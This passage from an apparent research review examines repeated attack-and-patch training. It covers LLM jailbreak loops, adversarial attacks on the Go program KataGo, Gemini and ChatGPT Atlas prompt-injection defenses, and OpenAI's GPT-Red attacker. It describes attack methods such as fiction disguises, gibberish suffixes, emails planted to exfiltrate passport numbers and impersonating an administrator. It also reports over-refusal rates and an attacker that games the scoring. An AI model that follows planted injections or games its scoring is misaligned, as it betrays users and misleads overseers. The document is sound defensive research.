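| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the defender did not refuse | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Average score of all attacks | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
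| Average score of each success | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The number of useful harmful answers halved, even though the attacker's total successes rose with every patch. Useful answers are the better measure of the defender's progress here, because the attacker's reward depended on them. The attacker presumably produced poor answers because it could no longer find many good ones.

However, the decline had almost stopped by the third round. On JailbreakBench requests, the attacker's average score fell from 0.46 to 0.31 and stayed there, so the small further drop in the table comes almost entirely from the other set. Some of the decline may also have nothing to do with safety, because a model that gets worse at answering questions in general is also less helpful to an attacker. After the first patch, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42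 to 5.50 out of 10.

### The price of the first round

The patched defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca collection, but this is an easy test because the helpful answers in its training data came from the same collection. On XSTest, it answered only 44.4% of the safe requests. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy but 8% of the harmless requests set in games or stories.

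Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this pattern a reasonable trade-off, because fiction and role-play are also the most common disguises for real jailbreaks. Their attacker had found these disguises on its own, and the defender learned to refuse requests that resembled them. Some of the defender's improvement against other attacks may therefore come from refusing fiction in general, since several of those attacks use similar framing. The researchers report over-refusal only for the first round, so the later gains may have come with even more of it.

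To test whether the choice of training attacks mattered, they trained a second defender the same way, but with stored PAIR attacks instead of those from the CHASE attacker. Its mean score fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the original defender. It was much stronger than the original against PAIR, with scores of 0.08 and 0.20 on the two sets of requests, compared with 0.45 and 0.57. But it barely resisted TAP, whose score fell by only 9% and 13%.

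The patch had almost no effect on TAP, a branching version of PAIR's search, as the nearness prediction would suggest. The comparison also supports training on a wider range of attacks, but it doesn't show that a trained attacker has to supply them, because the researchers didn't test a mixture of stored attacks from several families.

### Which attacks replace the old ones

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran only two rounds but recorded which kinds of attack succeeded in each. Their attacker was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It began with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaking, then analysed and revised its failed attempts and trained on its successful ones. The defender started from a model already protected by circuit breakers, a strong defence.

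They tested each pairing on 100 new goals with eight attempts per goal, and counted a goal as a success if any attempt worked.

| Attacker | Defender | Goals with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Unpatched | 55% |
| After its first training | Unpatched | 73% |
| After its first training | After the first patch | 4% |
| After its second training | After the first patch | 9% |
| After its second training | After the second patch | 7% |

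Retraining the attacker raised its success rate against the patched defender from 4% to 9%, still far below the original 73%. Nobody retrained the attacker after the second patch, so the final 7% may underestimate how often a retrained attacker would succeed.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker on another well-defended model outside the loop, where its success rate rose from 39% to 57% after the first training and 60% after the second. This is good evidence that the fall from 73% to 9% was mostly due to the patch rather than to the attacker getting worse.

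How much weakness remained is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues first tried a small model without special training in reasoning as the attacker. After a round of training, it succeeded on only 8% of goals against the unpatched defender. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attacker is too weak to find the defender's weaknesses, and a better attacker than the 32-billion-parameter model might find more of them in the patched defender.

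Fictional scenarios and role-play were the most common kind of successful strategy in the first round, at about 25%, but made up less than 5% in the second. The most common kinds in the second round were technical and neutral language (24%) and indirect questions and hypothetical scenarios (22%). Technical and academic framing had already accounted for about 20% of successes in the first round, so the attacker seems to have relied more on a strategy it could already use.

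Whether these replacements are near the old attacks depends on how one groups them. Wang and colleagues put hypothetical scenarios and fiction in separate categories, while Tava counted fiction and thought experiments as one family. With Tava's grouping, part of the change would be within a single family. These are also shares of a much smaller total, so technical framing probably succeeded far less often than before, even though its share grew.

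The second patch lowered the success rate of the attacker in the loop only from 9% to 7%. Another automated attack, which the loop had never used, fell from 100% to 96% after the first patch and to 38% after the second, as scored by a rule-based judge. When a language model scored these attacks, the unpatched defender already resisted most of them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a patch can close weaknesses that the developers' own attacker wasn't exploiting.

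### The promise of an equilibrium

Two projects trained the attacker and defender together instead of in separate rounds, aiming for an equilibrium in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, and neither role can see the other's reasoning. For a simplified, zero-sum version of this game, they prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely.

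The reasoning is short. Suppose a harmful answer has a negative score and a bare refusal scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score v at equilibrium must be at least zero. The attacker could switch to any other prompt x, so no prompt can give the defender less than v. The defender's score therefore satisfies

r(x) ≥ v ≥ 0 for every prompt x,

and a score of at least zero counts as safe. If the defender's replies to a prompt vary at random, the bound applies to their average score.

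Real training differs from the theorem in several ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. The proof allows the attacker to use any prompt, but the real attacker is a language model that rewrites given requests and is penalized for drifting from its original style, so it may never produce some prompts that would work. The theorem also counts an answer as safe whenever the judge rates it safe, even if the judge is wrong. In the experiments, the defender is rewarded for refusing harmful prompts and penalized for refusing harmless ones, whereas the proof assumes a refusal is worth exactly zero.

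The trained models were more robust but far from the theoretical endpoint. For Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the success rate of an attack that plans its approach over several messages fell only from 76% to 66%. Over-refusal did not increase in Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the CHASE experiment, which answered 92% of the safe XSTest requests before this training and 95% after it. Training against an adapting attacker therefore does not inevitably produce the 44.4% seen in the CHASE experiment, although the two projects graded answers differently.

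Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to treating the contest as a zero-sum game because they think it makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, without exposing any harmful behaviour. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender confuses the two kinds of request, either helping with a harmful one or deflecting a harmless one. They also use separate models for attacker and defender, because they think a model that can write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

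They show that an idealised version of this game has exactly one equilibrium. It assumes that the defender can adjust its replies to each prompt without affecting its replies to any other. Each side also incurs a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from its starting model. The defender's best behaviour is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β),

where π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x and R is the reward. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, a safe reply whose reward is higher by 1 becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to a harmful one than it was before. That is a large change, but the harmful reply never quite reaches a probability of zero. So even a perfect equilibrium in this game would make failures rarer without ruling them out.

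The defender based on Qwen2.5-7B became much harder to attack. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of optimised gibberish suffixes, which the attacker never used in training, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. Given ten attempts per goal, the attacker from the end of training succeeded on 55.6% of goals against the original model and 11.3% against the defender it had trained with. A stricter test would have frozen that defender and let the attacker continue training against it.

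The results also varied by model. On the DAN jailbreaks, the failure rate fell from 36.3% to 10.3% for Qwen but only from 49.3% to 42.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of harmless requests that resemble attacks, the share the Llama defender answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although its XSTest result improved slightly.

Both projects found that the defender learned more when the attacker adapted. On WildJailbreak, an AdvGame defender trained against an improving attacker failed 8.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for one trained against an attacker with no training in jailbreaking. But on HarmBench the two failure rates were nearly the same (4.7% and 5.1%).

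Liu and colleagues suggest that a changing defender also keeps the attacker's methods varied. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks. Tava's patches only delayed the loss of variety, perhaps because they were so small. The private reasoning also seems to matter, because the attacks became much less varied without it.

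### Why training can go round in circles

An equilibrium can exist without training ever reaching it. Suppose an attacker chooses between fiction and translation, and a defender that learns to guard against one gets worse at guarding against the other. Let x be the attacker's preference, from −1 for translation only to 1 for fiction only, and let y be the defender's guard on the same scale. The defender scores x × y, which is positive when it guards more against the attack the attacker prefers. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where both sides divide their efforts equally.

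If both sides repeatedly take a small step of size η in their own interest, their positions change as follows:

x → x − ηy  and  y → y + ηx.

The two sides circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it, because each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 steps. The attacker moves from fiction to translation as the defender learns to resist fiction, then returns to fiction once the defender has shifted to resisting translation. Continued training therefore gives the defender no lasting protection.

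The average position over a full circle is close to the equilibrium, which is why a common remedy in game theory is to train each side against a mixture of its opponent's past versions. Paulus and colleagues take a related approach, generating training examples with a running average of each model's weights. Without this averaging, the defender's failure rate rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. They suspect that, without averaging, a model overreacts to its most recent changes. Cycling could explain the higher failure rates, but so could ordinary instability, and they didn't test for cycling directly.

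Cycles like these arise only if learning one defence weakens another. The idealised AdvGame equilibrium rules this out by assumption, but a real language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training it on new attacks can therefore weaken its resistance to old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this by training each patch from the original defender on the stored successful attacks, instead of adding it on top of the previous patch.

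In their experiment, old attacks did not start working again. A published attack that disguises requests as computer code succeeded 68.5% of the time before the first patch and never after either patch. The other five known attacks they tested also failed every time after the second patch. This shows that the approach worked for two rounds, but it does not test whether stacked patches cause forgetting.

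The MART and CHASE experiments are more informative on that point, because both papers describe training that continues from the previous defender. The fixed prompts in MART became less successful in every round, and so did four of the five outside methods in CHASE. The fifth, translation, became more successful on one set of requests, but this happened after the first patch, so it was a new weakness rather than the return of an old one.

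None of these results shows how the last defender would do against the first attacker, or against the exact attacks from the first round. Two to four rounds may also be too few for a full circle. Testing every attacker against every defender, as in the table for GPT-Red, would help detect any circling.

### Replay and rerun results

The table lists attack success rates unless otherwise noted. Rates can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the experiments used different judges, goals and numbers of attempts.

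| Experiment | Patches | Attacker retrained? | Old attacks on the patched defender | New search against the patched defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 4 | Yes | Not measured | 29.7%, 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2% in rounds 1 to 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 1 | No, but it searched again | 92% before, 0.3% after (held-back prompts from the old searches) | 92% before, 39% after |
| Phi-3 cycle | Several, number not given | Human and automated red team | Harmful answers down 75% on average | Not measured |
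| CHASE | 3 | Yes | 100% before, 52% after the first stage of the first patch; not measured after a complete patch | 51% before, 62% after patch 1, 76% after patch 2; average score 0.47, 0.24, 0.22; not measured after patch 3 |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 2 | Yes, but not after the second patch | Attacker's own attacks not measured; published code attack 68.5% before, 0% after each patch | 73% before, 9% after patch 1; not measured after patch 2 (7% without retraining) |
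| Self-RedTeam | Continuous | Continuously | Not measured | Final attacker not measured; PAIR 21.8% before, 10.8% after (Qwen2.5-14B) |
| AdvGame | Continuous | Continuously | Not measured | Final attacker: 55.6% on the original model, 11.3% on the final defender (Qwen2.5-7B); no further training against the frozen defender |

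## Repeated adversarial training of Go programs

The language model experiments ran for only a few rounds and relied on judges that make mistakes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports nine rounds of adversarial training on a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them.

In Go, an attack succeeds if it wins the game, and the rules determine who has won. Unlike a language model, which can protect itself by refusing every request, a Go program can't refuse to play. Researchers can freeze a defender and train as many attackers against it as their computing resources allow. The best programs also play far better than people, so a general lack of skill can't explain their weaknesses.

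Even so, an attacker can sometimes exploit the scoring. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit, where an unfinished position might count as a win. It did this in 59% of its training games, and stopped only after the researchers scored such games as worse than an ordinary loss.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

The defender was KataGo, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Its strength depends on the number of positions it examines per move, called visits. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

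Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers by having them play against a frozen copy of KataGo. When an attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

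A new search against the patched KataGo found a completely different attack, called the cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it often doesn't detect the danger until one move before it loses the ring. The attack won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It did just as well against the unpatched version, so the patch had not created the weakness.

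The attacker is a poor player and loses to amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the attack from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Patches from hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. He added more positions as players found other versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Researchers then retrained the attacker against this version of KataGo and two later ones. The table shows how often the newest cyclic attacker won.

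| KataGo version | Time since first patch | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Unpatched | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Between the last two versions, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. The December attacker's success rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, but a retrained attacker won 75% of games.

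The attackers were trained differently, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The last attacker needed 293 GPU-days of further training (a GPU-day is one day of computation on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor), compared with 1,098 for the one before it, so there is also no sign that each patch made the next attack require more computation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attacker needed more training because its training schedule was slow and it happened to settle on an attack that was hard to improve.

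They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. This revives a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost. The attack won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, but became much less effective above 1,024 visits. The attack won none of more than 200 games against the May 2024 version.

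### Nine rounds of attack and patch

The second defence repeated the whole loop, starting from the June 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the new defender.

They also tested every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, while new attackers usually beat the earlier defenders. Both sides were therefore improving rather than cycling. The defenders probably kept beating earlier attackers because their training data still included games from every previous round.

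Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the defenders they had trained against, but the ninth attacker beat all the defenders, including those three. The researchers concluded that the weaker attackers had probably got stuck in training, not that those defenders were unusually robust. A developer who stopped after round 8 might have wrongly thought that the patches were working.

They then trained two new attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. One, the atari attacker, started from a copy of the original attacker saved before it discovered the cyclic attack. It is named for leaving many of its stones in atari, meaning the opponent could capture them on the next move. The other, the stalling attacker, started from the finished cyclic attacker and begins its games by passing several times.

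| Attacker against the ninth defender | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | GPU-days of training against this defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker from the loop | Not given | 59% | 1,005 |
| Atari attacker | 81% | 4% | 1,237 |
| Stalling attacker | 91% | 5% | 211 |

The two new attackers almost always lost at 4,096 visits, but this doesn't show that the defender was safe when it searched enough. The ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, even though it had never trained against a defender with more than 512. With more training, the new attackers might also have found an attack that worked at high search, since the original attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found one.

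The patches made the defender more robust. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo after 2,223 GPU-days of training. The best known attacker against the ninth defender won 59% after a total of 7,337 GPU-days. The patches also slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The unpatched version beat the ninth defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

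Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them. The nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days to train, while the nine patches took 282. Tseng and colleagues put the atari attacker's total compute, 1,401 GPU-days, at 5% of the defender's, but most of the defender's total went on learning to play Go. Everything added to the original KataGo, including the attackers used to train the defender, took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the atari attacker took about a fifth as much.

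### A different network

KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points of the board, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety by local patterns that fail for large rings. As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

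The new program played at about the level of a top professional, but the original cyclic attacker still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained attacker also did well against a similarly trained convolutional program, so its success didn't depend on a peculiarity of the transformer.

A mixture of the two designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a mixture reduced the original attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%, but the attacker was not retrained against it.

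Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play leaves these weaknesses, because a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistakes. They suggest policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains a program against a growing population of opponents. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested PSRO in the fighting game Street Fighter. Newly trained opponents still beat the resulting player about 97% of the time from one side of the screen and 88% from the other, compared with 96% and 91% against a player trained with a simpler method.

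Changes to self-play have worked better in smaller board games. *GARIP* (2026) trains a program against a running average of its past versions, then tests it against a new opponent trained to beat it. The method helped in games where ordinary self-play cycled through the same strategies. One was Connect Four, where the new opponent beat the program trained by ordinary self-play 79% of the time. The tests did not include programs that search ahead as KataGo does.

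### How similar the attacks were

Researchers trained 16 attackers against versions of KataGo with one of the three defences. Fifteen used a cyclic attack, and the other used the gift attack. At first sight, this strongly supports the nearness prediction.

The cyclic attacks varied. In the nine-round experiment, the second attacker put a very large group inside the ring. Attackers 4 to 6 built their own territory first and then let the defender in to complete the ring. Attackers 7 and 8 used inner groups with kos, fights in which the players take turns recapturing a stone. The ninth attacker tended to use a small diamond.

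A human player can beat all of these the same way, by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained on but not the general idea, much like Armstrong's vase-breaking robot.

The stalling attacker is the clearest case. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* describes the stalling attacker's inner groups as similar to the original attacker's, unlike those of the other new attackers. The ninth defender had trained against the original attacker and eight successors, and could beat all of them. Yet after 211 GPU-days of retraining, a close variant of the original attack succeeded again at 512 visits.

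But 15 out of 16 overstates the evidence for nearness, because 14 of the attackers started from one that already used the cyclic attack. Only the gift and atari attackers started from a copy that had not yet learned it. The gift attacker found a new kind of attack, while the atari attacker found a cyclic one but kept some habits of the copy it started from. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that the cyclic weakness survived patching, but little evidence about how often an independent search would find it.

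The grouping is also debatable. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, thought the gift and atari attacks both seemed to exploit a failure to look far enough ahead. On that view, the two attacks are near each other even though only one uses a ring. Both become much weaker when KataGo searches more, but so does the stalling attack.

Finding only similar attacks is not good evidence that the attack surface is small. The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspected that patching had left it few alternatives. But the December version had an easier weakness that this attacker had missed. The attacker they later trained against the May 2024 version used a larger ring and beat the December version more often at 65,536 visits (35% compared with 27%). Their Go expert needed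 more than 20 attempts to copy the first attack against the December version at 512 visits, but succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### What Go can tell us about language models

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be relatively easy to defend. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, KataGo plays far better than people, and the original weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. They conclude that if robustness can't be achieved in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks.

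Other differences make Go a harder test than many language models face. The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position and train for hundreds of GPU-days against a frozen copy. People can do this with an open language model, but a company that hosts its model can limit queries, suspend accounts and update the model during an attack. These measures protect less against attacks that people have already found elsewhere. The original cyclic attacker won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two Go programs it had never trained against, and the human expert didn't need access to KataGo's network during play.

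KataGo's networks are also much smaller than typical large language models. The patched ones that Tseng and colleagues attacked have between 26 and 47 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), while Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion. A larger network might learn the general idea of a ring from fewer examples, but none of these experiments tested that. A language model also learns from a large amount of human writing before anyone patches it, whereas KataGo learns mainly by playing itself. If self-play caused the cyclic weakness, language models may not have a weakness that is as persistent.

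The defenses also involved little adversarial training. All nine rounds of defender training together used only about 1.3% as much computation as training the original KataGo, and Wu's hand-made positions never made up more than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, but they would first need a way to find those attacks with much less computation.

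## Attack-and-patch loops on deployed models

Companies that offer language models to the public can spend much more on finding attacks than the researchers who patched KataGo. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models, and they call this the largest published safety training run of its kind. The defenders are also models that people use. But the companies run most of the tests themselves and decide which results to release. Most of their published results are about indirect prompt injections.

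### A patch for Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind patched Gemini 2.5. In the main test, a user asks the model to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that an attacker wrote. The attacker wants the model to use another tool to pass on private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. Because the attacker can't see the conversation, one planted text has to work on many different users. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool with the right information, so a judge's leniency can have little effect on the measured success rate.

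The team searched for such texts in three ways. Their version of TAP explores several rewordings and keeps those that bring the model's output closest to the desired tool call. In an actor-critic attack, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the defender is to make the call. Beam search adds random word fragments to a plain request and keeps the ones that make the call more likely, so its attacks end with strings of gibberish.

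To build the patch, the team used all three methods to attack a wide variety of conversations, then had a language model adapt the successful attacks into many thousands more. To get examples of the right behaviour, they added a warning to the end of the prompt telling the model not to expose private information, and kept the answers in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Training on these answers should teach the model to act as if the warning were always there. The team combined this with reinforcement learning. They included the email tool in the training data but left out the calendar tool to test how far the patch generalised.

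Shi and colleagues first tested the patched model, Gemini 2.5, by replaying attacks they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The 1,799 prompts containing these attacks all used tools missing from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% against Gemini 2.5, so the patch seemed to carry over well to new tools.

Then they ran the three searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each search obtained a passport number, in conversations that the search had not used.

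| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues point out that the replay alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness. Like the tools in the replay, the calendar tool was missing from the training data, yet TAP found a text that worked in 94.6% of conversations. Part of the gap between 18% and 94.6% is due to selection, because the replay averages over a large collection of attacks while the table counts only the best attack from each search, which is also the one a real attacker would use.

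For the same reason, the success rate of the most successful method is more informative than the average over the three methods. Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, and the mean of the table's entries falls by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker who can choose the method still succeeds in 53.6% of conversations with the email tool and 94.6% with the calendar tool.

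Like R2D2, the patch worked best against gibberish and much less well against fluent text. But R2D2 had trained only on gibberish, whereas the Gemini team had included fluent attacks from TAP and actor-critic in training, so a lack of fluent examples can't be the whole explanation. The zero for beam search may also overstate the patch's robustness. Shi and colleagues found that new attacks did worse than old ones against some other defences, and they suspect that these defences had made the search harder to guide without removing the weakness.

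The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patch, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues think the added capability probably made TAP and actor-critic success fall less than it otherwise would have. A model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The team had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and saw no gain in robustness comparable to the gain in general ability.

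Shi and colleagues also tested the warning as a defence. In the calendar test with the warning, TAP succeeded in 10.8% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The warning therefore reduced successful attacks much more than the training did, and the training evidently had not taught the model to behave as if the warning were always there, at least with this tool. The warning is hard to use in a real product, though, because people sometimes want a model to share their private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it suits their simple test and might do worse against attacks that need several tool calls.

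### Patching a browser agent in use

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the loop applied to a deployed product. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, so in December 2025 OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

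The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

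OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and feed it into the same loop.

The December update is a clear case of recurrence, since the search found a new class of attacks against an agent that OpenAI had been defending since before its release. It is harder to say whether outsiders would have found the same attacks. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from users, and OpenAI hopes this access will help it find exploits before outsiders do.

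There is little evidence of how well the update worked. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, OpenAI said the updated agent detected one injection attempt and flagged it to the user, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased.

### One iteration of GPT-Red

OpenAI published much more about GPT-Red in July 2026. Earlier versions of this attacker had supplied attacks to train every OpenAI model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's announcement. The finished version supplied attacks for GPT-5.6.

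GPT-Red itself learned by co-training with a population of defenders. Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task for the defender, such as a web search or a coding job, and chooses which defender will do it.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as posting an access key to an outside server. It also shows the attacker some of the context, typically the user's latest message.
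3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sometimes with a full record of how the defender responded, and submits one final attack. The program discards the practice runs.
4. Automated checks determine whether the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender continues from there.
6. It scores the attacker on whether the attack achieved its goal and the defender on whether it completed the original task.
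7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The checks in step 4 limit the attacker to what a real adversary could plausibly do. The attacker may change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. Some tasks also require the attack to fit a certain format or length. Without these limits, the attacker could win by editing something that no outsider could reach, and the defenders would train on attacks that could never happen.

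Wallace and colleagues add two checks for jailbreaks. One rejects attacks in which the user supplies the forbidden material and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

Some false successes still get through. In tests of direct injection, where a user tries to override a developer's instructions, attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions by writing requests for which a reasonable answer technically broke a rule. The automated judge counted these answers as failures. A defender trained on such cases learns the judge's interpretation of the rule, which may not be the one the developer intended.

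The attacker's and defender's rewards depend on the kind of attack. For indirect injections, the two rewards aren't exact opposites, because the defender also has to finish its task. For direct injections, a program can usually check whether the defender broke a rule, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, the attacker tries to raise, and the defender to lower, a judge's grade of how close the answer comes to the most harmful answer possible.

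Wallace and colleagues began with a single defender, but attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks, similar to the loss of diversity in smaller models. A varied population of defenders makes such narrow attacks less rewarding, because a trick that works on one defender may fail on another. Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed this remedy but did not test it. In an early test by Wallace and colleagues with nine fixed defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always succeed against the rest, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. The evidence for the remedy is encouraging but mostly qualitative, because Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them.

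### What changed during co-training

To study how attacker and defender affect each other, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with direct injections. The attacker was an internal model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model.

Within a single training run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist the current strategy, then rose again when the attacker found a new one. A test during one of the dips would therefore make the defender look safer than it is, as happened with some of the weaker attackers in the Go experiments.

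Wallace and colleagues describe some of the successive strategies but don't measure how similar they were. Early attacks tended to be simple, such as text disguised as new system instructions. Attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning appeared only later in training. When these succeed, the defender treats the attacker's plan as something it has already thought through.

These attacks differ in wording and complexity, but all disguise untrusted text as something the defender has reason to trust. GPT-Red used a similar disguise on a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then posed to the live agent as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

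The attacks are near each other when grouped by this shared trick, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. But the attacker may have moved from simple to complex versions because it was becoming more skilled, not because patches had blocked the simple ones. Training an attacker for the same length of time against an unpatched defender would help separate these explanations.

The researchers also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new, so they had not simply forgotten old tricks while learning new ones. The defenders' resistance to direct injections on separate tests also rose almost steadily during training, and they ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. These results look much more like both sides improving than like both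 repeatedly cycling through the same strategies.

Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn became good mainly at beating that defender. They did worse against other defenders and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding in Self-RedTeam.

### Stored attacks and new searches against GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red had finished its own training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6. To see whether GPT-5.6 could resist stronger attacks than those it had learned from, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked over several trials against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding.

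| Test | Replay or rerun | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, unseen datasets and agentic coding | Replay | More than 50%, up to 89% |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning | Replay | 95.9% (5.2% for GPT-5.1) |
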